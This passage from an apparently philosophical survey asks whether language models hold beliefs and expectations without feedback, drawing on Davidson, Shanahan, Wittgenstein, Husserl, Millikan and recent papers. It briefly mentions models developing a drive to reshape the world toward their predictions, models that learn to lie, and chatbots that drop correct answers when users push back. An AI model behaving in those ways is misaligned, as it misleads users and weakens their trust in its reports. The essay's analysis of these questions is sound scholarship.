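In the tightest version of the feedback loop, the model learns continually online. Its outputs and the users' responses immediately become a training signal, so the gardener's complaint changes the weights soon after it arrives. This is close to what Sutton wants. Kulveit and colleagues consider a loop tighter when it takes less time, successive versions share more of their weights, and the interaction makes up more of the training data. They also require a later version to be similar enough to an earlier one to identify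 with it. Otherwise the later model would be reading about the effects of some other system's actions. The forum post *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* makes the same argument by describing a GPT that encounters more and more conversations containing its own words, until it might start to recognise them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to improve a model's predictions and, as the loop tightens, to make the model more self-aware. Observing the effects of your actions is a good way to find out which part of the world is you. A person trying to find themselves on dozens of security camera screens could look for someone with the right colour of hair, but waving a hand would be quicker. They also expect models to develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intends this.

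The prediction about a drive depends on a step that the paper doesn't supply. If a model's replies made people write more predictably, the next model would have a lower loss on their text. But the ordinary training step treats each text as fixed and only adjusts the weights to predict it better. It doesn't trace the text back to the earlier replies that helped cause it, so it doesn't strengthen whatever produced those replies. The model's outputs could affect its inputs for many generations without any pressure to make those effects useful. To create that pressure, something has to credit the outputs for their consequences, as a reward does in reinforcement learning, or as the error does in temporal-difference learning when it strengthens the move that captured the piece.

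## The view that belief and understanding require self-correction

A system can receive an error and change because of it without noticing that it was wrong. The chess-playing system of the previous section lowers the value of a position from 0.8 to 0.76 after a strong reply, but nothing in it represents the 0.8 as a mistake. Sutton's standard requires no more than this. The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a much stricter standard in his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), arguing that only a creature that can be surprised has beliefs, and that surprise involves recognising that you believed something false.

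### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. Davidson says that to be surprised, the man must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he has come to believe, and that losing the belief isn't enough. That awareness is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.

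The philosopher Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the essay's argument in three premises:

1. All propositional attitudes require a background of beliefs. (A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. Expecting that a friend will call is one too.)
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

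If all three premises are true, a creature without language has no expectations in the sense of expecting *that* something will happen. The coin example supports the second premise. Anyone who believes there is a coin in their pocket could find out that there isn't. Davidson thought that any single belief depends on a large stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without sometimes being surprised about whether those beliefs were correct.

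Suppose a user corrects a language model, and its probability for "sofa" rises from 0.3 to 0.9. By Davidson's standard, this shows that the model changed its prediction, but not that it was surprised. For Davidson, surprise requires a demanding form of registration, one of the four criteria for expectation, in which the system recognises its earlier state as its own and as false. Changing the weights wouldn't show this either, because a lasting change can occur without such recognition, just as a temporary one can.

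The main objection is that babies and animals seem surprised without having any such concept. A baby who has watched someone hide a toy under a cloth will stare if the toy is gone when the cloth comes off. Davidson could answer that the baby is only startled, since he allowed that a creature without beliefs can be startled. For him, successfully explaining what animals do by attributing beliefs to them doesn't prove that they have beliefs. He granted that we explain animals this way and often have no better explanation, but someone who knew no better might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, by saying that it wants to destroy the aeroplane.

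"Startled" describes the effect of a loud bang better than it describes the baby's stare, which depends on what the baby saw earlier. The baby wouldn't stare at an empty patch of floor if nobody had hidden a toy there. It seems to register a fact about the toy, that it isn't where it should be. Davidson needs the baby to register something about its own belief, and his coin example shows only that adult surprise can include this. In one of Ludwig's examples, he sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside, walks closer, and two minutes later sees a small withered tree. He has to give up one of his beliefs to stay consistent, but he points out that this doesn't require the concept of belief. Davidson seems to have described a sophisticated kind of surprise that people have, and it is doubtful that every expectation depends on it.

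### Two points of view on one world

Having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief can be false, and therefore that the world is a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks. Davidson argued that a creature gets this idea from communicating with others.

Davidson offered an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could see which direction a tower was in but couldn't work out how far away it was. Someone who can move could see the tower at a right angle to their path, walk 100 metres along the path, and then see it at 45 degrees, which means the tower is 100 metres from where they started. In Davidson's triangulation, the two viewpoints belong to two people responding to the same object, and the language between them is the baseline. Because the other person may see the object differently, each can understand what it is to be wrong about it.

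Davidson admitted that he couldn't prove this was the only way to acquire the idea, and offered the analogy instead. Ludwig finds two gaps in the analogy. One person can supply both points of view by looking twice, as on the hillside, and creatures without language might still recognise each other's thoughts. Ludwig also doubts that a thinker must actually have communicated with anyone, because having a concept depends on what you can do with it, not on how you acquired it.

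A chatbot's conversation has a rough counterpart to looking twice. If a model has written that the cat sat on the mat and the user replies "No, it was on the sofa", both claims are in the model's context, and it may well write that it was wrong. That sentence has the form of a statement about an earlier belief. But models learn from many apologies written by people, so the sentence by itself is weak evidence of the recognition that Davidson had in mind.

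Davidson also distrusted typed conversation for a separate reason. In an essay on Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine for thought by questioning it through a terminal, he argued that the questioner couldn't tell whether the machine meant anything by its words, because the questioner couldn't see how those words connected with things in the world. The machine's programmer might have understood those connections but given the machine only links between words. Davidson wanted the questioner to watch the machine interact with things in the world.

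This puts language models in nearly the opposite position to animals. Davidson doubted that a dog barking up an oak believes that the cat went up that oak, partly because nothing the dog does distinguishes this from believing that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A chatbot can easily discuss the difference between the two beliefs, but it has never encountered a cat. It gets plenty of responses from other speakers, but an ordinary text conversation includes no object that both it and the speaker can perceive.

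### Shanahan's argument about evidence

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, applied a related requirement to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022, revised 2023). He cites "Rational Animals" in a footnote, but while Davidson asked whether there can be belief without language, Shanahan asks what has to be true of a system before the sentences it produces express beliefs.

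He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a fictional question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural for her to say that both of them knew. Shanahan thinks that this is a harmless figure of speech in BOT's case, like saying that a phone thinks it's in the car park, but that it isn't literally true. Put in order, his argument runs:

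1. To have beliefs about the world in the full sense, a system must be able to distinguish truth from falsehood.
2. An essential part of this is the ability to update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.
3. A bare language model, meaning only the network and its trained weights, has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. It also can't apply any other outside check, such as agreement with other speakers.
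4. A bare language model therefore has no beliefs about the world, however accurate its words are.

The requirement applies to a system's abilities as a whole. Bob may never check what he said about Burundi, but he could look at a map, ask somebody who knows, or argue about it with a friend. So Shanahan doesn't require Bob to test each belief against the world while he holds it.

This argument relies on the lack of feedback for its third premise. Patel's reply to Sutton applies here too, since a deployed model does adjust within its context. When a prompt contains a few worked examples and the model then solves a similar problem, Shanahan says that the model is completing a pattern and that it is misleading to say the prompt taught it to reason. His remarks suggest he would say that a user's correction likewise only changes which text is likely to come next. But this explains how the change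 happens, while the second premise concerns whether the change is appropriate to the evidence. If a model changed its answer when shown a good map but kept it when a user was bluffing, it would meet at least part of that premise's requirement. Experiments on belief revision can test whether models do this.

Shanahan also argues, without mentioning feedback, that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing a fact expressed by "twinkle twinkle little", since the phrase doesn't express one.

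In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer this much as Astral Codex Ten answered Sutton, by separating what shaped a system from what the system does. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about some matters as a by-product. A model might likewise predict text better by internally distinguishing true sentences from false ones. But it could do that very well and still be unable to correct its mistakes, so this reply doesn't answer the argument about evidence.

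### Systems that look things up, see or move

Shanahan calls it a category mistake to say that a bare model has beliefs, but says it at least makes sense to speak of a whole system built around one having them. In his view, BOT still doesn't have beliefs because it is too simple, adding only some software to manage turns in the conversation.

He then considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia or another reliable source and edits the model's weights to keep its facts accurate. He accepts that talk of belief is more compelling here, provided it refers to the whole system. But he cautions that when Alice looks up Burundi, she does more than update a model of word sequences in her head. She is a language-using animal who shares a world with other speakers, and people's expectations about each other's beliefs rest on a common evolutionary heritage.

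This objection is different from the one about evidence. A system that looked things up and corrected itself would meet the requirement to update, at least in part, but it still wouldn't share a form of life with us. Shanahan calls this an important consideration in deciding how to talk, though he doesn't make it a strict condition. He uses "really" to ask whether we would still want to use the word "belief" once we knew how the system worked, and says he isn't assuming some deep fact of the matter.

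He writes that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for an imaginary system that generates claims about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then trains its language model not to repeat the false ones. Most of the systems he knew of instead used a frozen model of which words go with which images. Such a model may label a picture as containing a dog because it shows a kennel, since the two often appear together.

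Shanahan's example of a robot system is SayCan, in which a language model suggests and scores actions that might help with a request such as clearing up a spill. A separate perception module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently possible, which may depend on whether a sponge is within reach. The system combines the two scores and tries the best action. The robot's choices therefore respond to evidence, but the language model was trained on text alone, and its suggestions don't take account of what is in the room. Shanahan recommends as much caution about such robots as about systems without bodies, because the robots use so little language and didn't learn it by talking to others in a shared world. Putting a model in a body doesn't automatically give the model feedback, and even a system that gets feedback as a whole must still meet Shanahan's requirement of a shared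 life.

### Whether a model can aim at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but believing it is a mistake simply because it's false. They conclude that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining.

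On their account, a model that has only been pre-trained has no states with that standard. Its states are good if they help to predict the training text, and a simpler but false picture of the world might sometimes predict the text better. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's states a new function, and they can then be beliefs. Giving the model a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect.

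Shanahan disagrees about post-training. He thinks the result is still a model of how human text continues, slightly skewed towards what users and raters approve of. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. They answer that a similar question arises about whether human perception connects us to the truth or only to how things appear. Either way, the standard comes from past training, so a model could keep it through a long deployment in which nobody corrects anything.

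If models can have beliefs, we can ask how strongly they hold them. Next-token probabilities don't answer this directly, since they belong to tokens and not to claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a claim is true and comparing its probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

strength of belief = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

Suppose someone asks a model whether Burundi is south of Rwanda. All the ways of saying yes have a total probability of 0.6, all the ways of saying no have 0.2, and evasions have the remaining 0.2. The model's strength of belief that it is would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the measure would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

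They argue that these strengths ought to be coherent in any model that aims at truth. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is also 0.52 if it stays dry. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in both cases. The incoherent model is therefore further from the truth than it needs to be, whether or not it rains. This argument doesn't depend on the model finding out whether it rained, so the norm applies even to a system that gets no feedback.

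Hofweber and colleagues say, however, that norms for changing beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They therefore accept that a system can have beliefs without a proper way to revise them, which Shanahan rules out. But their reason is open to question. They say that people get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others through communication, and a user's message looks a lot like communication. If such a message counts as evidence, the norms for changing beliefs do apply to models, and models can violate them.

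They also say that when developers edit a model's weights to correct a false belief, the change comes from outside and isn't a rational process for the model. Shanahan's distinction between model and system complicates this. In his example of a system that consults Wikipedia, the editing takes place inside the system, so a change to the weights that would be interference with the model could be part of how the system revises its own beliefs.

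### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, because its behaviour is limited and nobody can pay it for honest answers. Their usual tool is a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's activations and tries to work out from them whether the model treats a sentence as true. They propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

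- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about settled matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that separated true from false sentences well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is also weak evidence, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent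 as "this is true". The pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing the output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher shifts the model's activations towards representing "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model starts recommending a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

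A model could meet all four standards with frozen weights and no new information from the world. Herrmann and Levinstein consider whether beliefs should also be coherent over time, as people expect of each other, but leave the question open. They note that philosophers agree less about such requirements than about coherence at a single moment, and that researchers don't yet have good ways to compare a model's beliefs at different times. They allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs within a conversation, and suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability there.

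Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a study of David Hume's theory of causal belief, notes that gap and offers one way to think about it, taken from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Leitgeb ties belief in a claim to a probability that stays above one half on learning anything compatible with the claim. Suppose a model gives Burundi 0.6, Tanzania 0.25 and Uganda 0.15 as the country south of Rwanda. Ruling out either of the others makes Burundi more probable, so this can be a stable belief. If the figures are instead 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, "Burundi or Uganda" has a probability of 0.65, higher than Burundi's 0.6 in the first case. But on learning that the answer isn't Burundi, the model should lower it to 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.42. On Leitgeb's account, the model never believed that claim, despite its high probability.

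Wu applies this to chatbots that abandon a correct answer when a user merely challenges it. Suppose the first answer expressed a stable belief, the challenge was compatible with everything the model believed, and the model updated by the rules of probability and reported its beliefs faithfully. Then the second answer can't express a belief in the contrary, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Wu points out that the experiments don't show which. The model may never have held the belief, or it may still hold it and have changed only its answer. Stability over time is therefore a useful addition to the four standards, but researchers need to measure it in the model's internal states as well as its answers.

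### Meaning and the intention to say something

Some philosophers deny that a language model's sentences mean anything, which would undercut the idea that those sentences express beliefs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

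Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment and assumes that this is what she means. They think that what Sita said is false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true, because her intention determined which kind of bat the sentence was about. They extend this point to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and then to all words, since a string of letters has no meaning of its own and could belong to any number of possible languages.

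Feedback plays no part in this premise. Sita's sentence had its meaning when she spoke, whether or not anyone corrected her. The other premise, that models lack intentions, relies partly on how they are trained. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that text alone gives a model no information about the things words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them. They credit a similar argument to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who held in 2020 that language models can't form such intentions without independent causal contact with things like bats and briefcases. A text-only model that developers retrained every night on its users' corrections would still lack this contact, and a model with a camera might have some of it even if nobody ever corrected it.

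A common reply is that people also talk about things they have never met. Anyone can refer to Aristotle by using the name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers sometimes borrow meanings in this way. If Sita had overheard the remark about the bat and repeated it without knowing which kind was meant, the earlier speaker's intention would determine its meaning. They consider this rare among people, but it might be the normal case for a language model. The reply is harder to defend when a model composes a new sentence about a bat, because it isn't repeating any particular speaker. The rest of its text may still make the subject obvious, for example by mentioning wings and fur. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Sita's listeners also found their interpretation obvious, and they were wrong. But those listeners were wrong because they missed Sita's intention, and it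 is less clear what a reader of the model's sentence would be missing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write.

Shanahan says that BOT has no communicative intent either. In his description, Bob understands that the question comes from Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes, and after many years he knows a good deal about what she wants to know. Speaking with this kind of intent involves anticipating an effect on the listener. Years of seeing how Alice reacts no doubt made Bob better at this, so feedback matters to how he acquired the ability. But he has the intent before she reacts, and he would have had it even if she had left the room without hearing him.

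In a study of Hume, Wu asks what a learner that updated perfectly would still lack. Hume thought that people get the idea of one event making another happen from a feeling, that of the mind being drawn from an event to the one that usually follows it. Wu argues that correct updating doesn't explain where a learner's idea of a cause came from, and leaves open whether a language model feels anything. Models that learn about the world only from text also face a more practical problem, because how often people report something can differ from how often it happens. Wu cites a study in which text-only models' estimates of the colours of objects were closer to the frequencies in text than to people's judgments of the colours. People seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow, so more text of the same kind would improve such a model's predictions of what people write about bananas but could leave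 it just as wrong about their colour.

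## The view that expectation needs no feedback while it is held

Sutton and Shanahan both judge a system partly by how it would respond once the facts came in. On a third view, that response is irrelevant to whether the system has expectations. Someone waiting on Wednesday for a parcel due on Friday already expects a parcel and not a phone call, and nothing that happens on Friday can change what they expected. So the content of an expectation, meaning what is expected, must come from something earlier than the outcome. If that's right, we can't deny that a deployed model has expectations just because it rarely learns how its predictions turned out.

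The argument goes back to a disagreement between Bertrand Russell and his former student Wittgenstein, which began with desire.

### What a hungry animal wants

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), tried to explain desire without assuming any idea of the thing desired. For Russell, a hungry animal can desire food without picturing it. Discomfort makes it active, it goes where food is often found, and once it has eaten it settles down. Russell called this series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The cycle's purpose is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal "desires" that result for as long as the cycle lasts. The account fits a bird building its first nest, which can hardly have the chicks in mind. Russell believed it also applied to people, who would often have to find out what they want by seeing what satisfies them.

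In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann quotes Wittgenstein's best-known objection to Russell's theory. Suppose I want an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so hard that I lose my appetite. On Russell's theory, I wanted the punch, because it ended my desire for the apple.

Russell had a partial defence, because his definition sets aside cycles that an accident interrupts. He could also say that my movements tended to lead to eating, not to being punched. But this doesn't help with a milder case of Wittgenstein's, in which someone wishes for an apple and is satisfied by a pear, because rummaging in a fruit bowl tends to produce either. We would ordinarily say that the person wished for an apple and didn't get one, even though they are now content, but we can't say this under Russell's definition.

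Baumann distinguishes between satisfying a desire and fulfilling it. An event satisfies a desire if it ends the wanting, and fulfils it if it is what the person wanted. Annie can get the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or get a cheese one and be happier than the ham would have made her. He argues that Russell was still right about something important, because fulfilment and satisfaction come together when a rational person knows their own desires. Later experience can therefore help us learn what we want, but it does not make it true that we wanted it.

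### The train and the gunshot

Russell's account of expectation is less extreme. In his example, you arrive at the station expecting a train at a particular hour and find it there. You first had an image accompanied by belief, and then a sensation. Russell asked how you could know that the sensation resembles the earlier image, since the image may have gone or changed by then. He saw little hope of an answer, so he looked at causes and effects instead. Seeing the train gives you a feeling of expectedness, connected with your memory of having expected it, and the expectation may already have led you to act suitably, for example by buying a ticket. He defined this whole experience as verification and said that it constitutes the truth of the expectation.

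Here the later experience determines whether the expectation was true, but not what you expected, because the image was of a train from the start. Russell writes a few pages later that we know what a proposition means when we know what would make it true and what would make it false, whether or not we know which it is. So he and Wittgenstein were closer on expectation than on desire. It is still doubtful that the truth of an expectation can consist in an experience. A passenger who faints on the platform a minute before her train arrives on time has no feeling of expectedness, but it seems more natural to say that she was right and didn't find out than that nothing made her right.

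Wittgenstein's own treatment is in his *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death. Someone sees a gun pointed and says "I expect a report", meaning a bang, and the shot is fired. The bang itself fulfils the expectation. It doesn't just accompany a feeling of fulfilment, like a second guest arriving with the one you invited. But the bang was not already in the expectation. If it was quieter than expected, that doesn't mean the expectation contained a louder one.

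Wittgenstein's solution is that "it is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact." The words "he is coming" mean the same in "I expect he is coming" as in "He is coming", and anyone who understands them knows what would count as fulfilment. Similarly, carrying out the order to shut the door is called shutting the door, and nobody has to wait for the door to move to know what the order was. He concludes that an expectation divides all possible events into those that accord with it and those that don't, unless its expression is indefinite.

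A chatbot's sentence "It will rain in Lisbon tomorrow" easily passes this test, but the next-token probabilities behind it don't. In the earlier example, the model put 0.6 on "mat", 0.3 on "sofa" and 0.1 on "roof". If "sofa" comes, it seems wrong to say either that it accords with that distribution or that it doesn't. The nearest thing to fulfilment is for "mat" to follow about six times in ten over many similar contexts, which no single token can show. So Wittgenstein's account fits the model's sentences much better than its probabilities, although people usually mean the probabilities when they call a language model a predictor.

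A sentence can come true without being anyone's expectation, as a slip of paper in a fortune cookie can. Wittgenstein writes that an arrow points only in the application a living being makes of it, and his picture of someone expecting a visitor includes walking up and down and looking at the clock. He gives good reasons to think that an expectation has content before its outcome occurs, but no reason to think that a language model can have expectations.

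### The two postmen

Tim Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, doubts that remarks about language explain very much here. In an earlier text, Wittgenstein had put his point about wishes as a rule for the use of signs, which for expectation becomes:

the expectation that p = the expectation that the event p fulfils

Crane imagines that he expects the postman to bring his mail in the morning. He doesn't know that the neighbourhood has two postmen. Mr Jones comes on Monday and Mr Smith on Tuesday, and both deliveries fulfil the same expectation. Mr Smith is also the local parson. Crane would be astonished to find the parson in his yard with a mailbag, yet this would fulfil his expectation. We can't learn this from the rule, because it describes what fulfils the expectation only in the expectation's own words.

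He therefore distinguishes the object of an expectation, which is the event that fulfils it, from its content, which is how the person conceives of that event. The content represents a type of event, and any event of that type would fulfil the expectation.

A defender of Wittgenstein might answer that ordinary language already covers the case, because a parson who delivers the mail is a postman and we all know how to use that word. This does not answer Crane's underlying complaint. Once we know that a state is an expectation that the postman will come, we can use the rule to work out what would fulfil it, but the rule doesn't explain why the state has that content. We rarely have to ask this about people, because they tell us what they expect, but it is the main question about a language model. When a network processes "The cat sat on the", an onlooker could describe its state as being about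 the next word, about where this cat is, or about nothing at all, and each description has different conditions of fulfilment.

This doesn't affect the claim about timing, since Crane's expectation had its content before either postman set out. But anyone who claims that models have expectations without feedback must also explain where their content comes from.

### Husserl on the next note

The philosopher Edmund Husserl described expectation as part of all perception. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) summarises his account using a melody. As you hear the present note, you are still conscious of the notes just past, which Husserl called retention, and you sense what is about to come, which he called protention. Without both, you would hear a string of unconnected notes.

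A protention is tacit and immediate, unlike an explicit thought about the future such as looking forward to a holiday. Husserl spoke of fulfilment when the next note fits the protention, and of frustration, disappointment or surprise when it doesn't. Albarracin and colleagues point out that these are technical terms, and that the experiences they describe don't require focused awareness. Surprise in Husserl's sense therefore requires much less than surprise in Davidson's, which involves recognising that one of your beliefs was false.

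He also used the term "empty intention" for a state directed at something that isn't itself present to you. If you stand in front of an oak, you take it to have a back. You don't picture the branches there in any particular way, but you aren't open to just anything. Albarracin and colleagues describe the ways the experience could continue without surprising you as a set of trails. More or fewer branches would fit these trails, but a sign nailed to the trunk or spray paint would not. If you walk round and find paint, the surprise changes your background knowledge, and next time you will see the tree as one with paint on its back.

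Writers can use Husserl on either side of the argument about language models. On one reading, the empty intention comes first and is complete in itself. If you walk away from the oak without seeing its back, you still took it to have one. An anticipation that is never fulfilled is still an anticipation, so a model's lack of feedback wouldn't matter.

On the other reading, a state counts as an anticipation because it could be disappointed. A system that carried on in exactly the same way whether it met branches, spray paint or thin air wouldn't be anticipating a tree. The disappointment doesn't have to happen, but it has to be possible for that system. Similarly, a vase that is never dropped can still be fragile, but only if it would break when dropped.

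The second reading seems closer to Husserl, for whom anticipation, fulfilment and frustration are all parts of one continuous flow. It requires only that the system would register a mismatch if one reached it. It doesn't obviously require the lasting trace, which Husserl treats as something that builds up afterwards. Albarracin and colleagues match his terms with parts of an active inference model, in which changing estimates of the current situation correspond to perceptual experience and slower-changing parameters correspond to background knowledge. If we extend the comparison to a language model, activations would correspond to the estimates and weights to the parameters. A deployed model with fixed weights could then be surprised for a moment without learning from it, provided that something in its activations responds to the mismatch.

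### The father's will and the forgotten visitor

A person can expect something even when he knows he will never find out whether it happens. For example, a father writing his will may expect his two sons to quarrel over the house after he dies. In a lecture that Baumann quotes, Wittgenstein said that "what you now wish or expect is not a matter of future experience", since it may never be fulfilled. The father's case is stronger, because he couldn't experience the outcome even if it came.

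So an expectation doesn't require that the event itself be able to surprise the person who holds it. Sutton could reply that the father could still have been surprised while he lived, since a letter from his sons saying they had agreed to sell the house would have changed his mind. That is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from feedback about outcomes to sensitivity to evidence. Even that may be too much to require of each expectation. A man with a paranoid delusion may be certain that the police are about to arrive, whatever anyone tells him, and he does expect them. Sensitivity to evidence is more plausible as a requirement on the person as a whole, who changes his mind about many other things.

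Suppose a chatbot forecasts rain in Lisbon tomorrow. On this view, it matters little that nobody will tell the chatbot whether it rained. How it would respond if the user said the forecast had changed matters more.

Anterograde amnesia, which prevents people from forming lasting new memories of events, is a test case for a different requirement, that an outcome must leave a lasting change. Suppose a nurse tells a patient with this condition that his wife is on her way up in the lift. He straightens his collar and watches the door. When a doctor walks in instead, he looks disappointed and asks where his wife is. An hour later he remembers none of it. His state was about something specific, it prepared him, he registered the mismatch, and he revised what he expected next. If he was expecting his wife, then expectation doesn't require the outcome to change a person permanently.

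A small change in the timing removes registration too. Suppose the nurse tells the patient at three o'clock that his wife will come at four, and he has forgotten by ten past three. His wife arrives on time and he is amazed to see her. At three o'clock he expected her, and he was right. Russell's definition of verification doesn't fit this case, since it requires a memory of the expectation and the patient no longer has one.

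Several AI researchers have compared language models with such patients. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, did so in a June 2025 talk, contrasting a model with a new colleague who gradually gets to know the company. Behrouz and colleagues at Google make the comparison in *Nested Learning* (2025). They note that a model has access to its distant past, up to the end of pre-training, and to its immediate present, in the context window, but forms no new long-term memories.

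The comparison holds for how a model stores information. Its weights resemble the memories from before the injury, and its context resembles what the patient can keep in mind during a conversation. The notes that some chat software saves and adds to later contexts resemble the notebooks that some patients carry. But the comparison isn't exact. Henry Molaison, the most famous of these patients, got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. A deployed model whose weights stay fixed doesn't improve in this way.

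A more important limit of the comparison is that people dispute whether a language model is surprised even in the moment. We know that the patient was surprised because we saw his face fall, and because he is a human being whose surprises nobody doubted before his illness. The comparison is therefore a good answer to the claim that a model can't expect anything because its weights don't change, but it doesn't address the suspicion that nothing in the model registers a mismatch when it occurs.

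### Content from past selection

An expectation might get its content from earlier events rather than later ones. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an account of this kind from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is pumping, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive and have offspring. Inner states can have functions in the same sense. If a state in an animal's brain helped its ancestors because it correlated with the presence of food and the rest of the animal used it to find food, then the state is about food. The state can also be wrong. It is still about food when no food is present, just as a diseased heart's function is still pumping when it fails to pump.

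Russell came close to this idea with the example of a thermometer that goes down in warm weather and up in cold. It responds to temperature as precisely as an ordinary one. He concluded that an accurate response counts as knowledge only if it also suits a purpose. Millikan explains where the purpose comes from when nobody designed the instrument.

On this account, a function persists after the selection that produced it stops. A heart has the function of pumping blood because of past natural selection, whether or not selection is acting on it now. Training a language model also selects, because it keeps changes to the weights that lower the loss. If a pattern of activations lowered the loss because it correlated with some fact, and later layers used it for that correlation, the pattern may be about that fact. It would still be about that fact after developers fixed the weights, even in a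 conversation where nobody corrects the model. This view still requires feedback, but the model can receive all of it before deployment.

Coelho Mollo and Millière applied this approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the central one is whether a model's internal states are about things in the world. They think that some models can meet this condition, particularly after post-training on human feedback, because the feedback adds a standard from outside the text. For example, a rater who rejects "Burundi lies north of Rwanda" is judging the sentence by where the countries are. They also argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

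One objection is that the training history may give a model's states content only about text. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies, so the state in its brain could be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. All three occurred together while the frog's ancestors evolved, which makes it hard to say which of them selection favoured. For a language model, "the next word is 'sofa'" and "the cat is on the sofa" similarly tend to be true together, at least in stories that are truthful about where the cat is.

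In models, we can distinguish predicting text from tracking the world by looking at cases where the text is false. In those cases pre-training favoured what the author wrote over what was true, so every successful state has succeeded by helping to predict text. Some may have done this by tracking the world, as a model might when it continues a page of hourly temperatures. The objection therefore leaves open that pre-training can produce states about the world, but it shows that each claim to have found one needs its own defence, and that a low loss isn't enough. Post-training strengthens the case, though what raters approve of can also differ from what is true.

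A second difficulty, specific to expectation, is that the probability on "mat" is used differently in deployment than in pre-training. In pre-training, its function was to match what an author would write next. In deployment, the software uses it to choose what the model writes. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but a feather now used for flight isn't for warmth merely because of that history. So a history of predicting other people's text is a better reason to credit the model with expectations about the user's next words than about its own.

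Many philosophers also find it hard to accept that history could matter so much. Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical copy of him. A file of random numbers could likewise happen to match the weights of a trained model. On the historical account, the trained model might expect things and the accidental one would not, although both would give the same probabilities in every conversation.

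### Content from successful prediction

The accidental copy is not a problem for interpretivism, a view best known from the work of Daniel Dennett. If you play chess against a computer, you can predict its next move better by assuming that it wants to win, sees what is on the board and will choose sensibly than by tracing its circuits. Dennett held that a system has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it when attributing them lets us predict its behaviour reliably and well. On this view, the system's behaviour must be coherent, but the system needs no special history or feedback.

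Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something is enough to predict its answers to many differently worded questions. They used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher on average. The prompts never gave the models the true answers.

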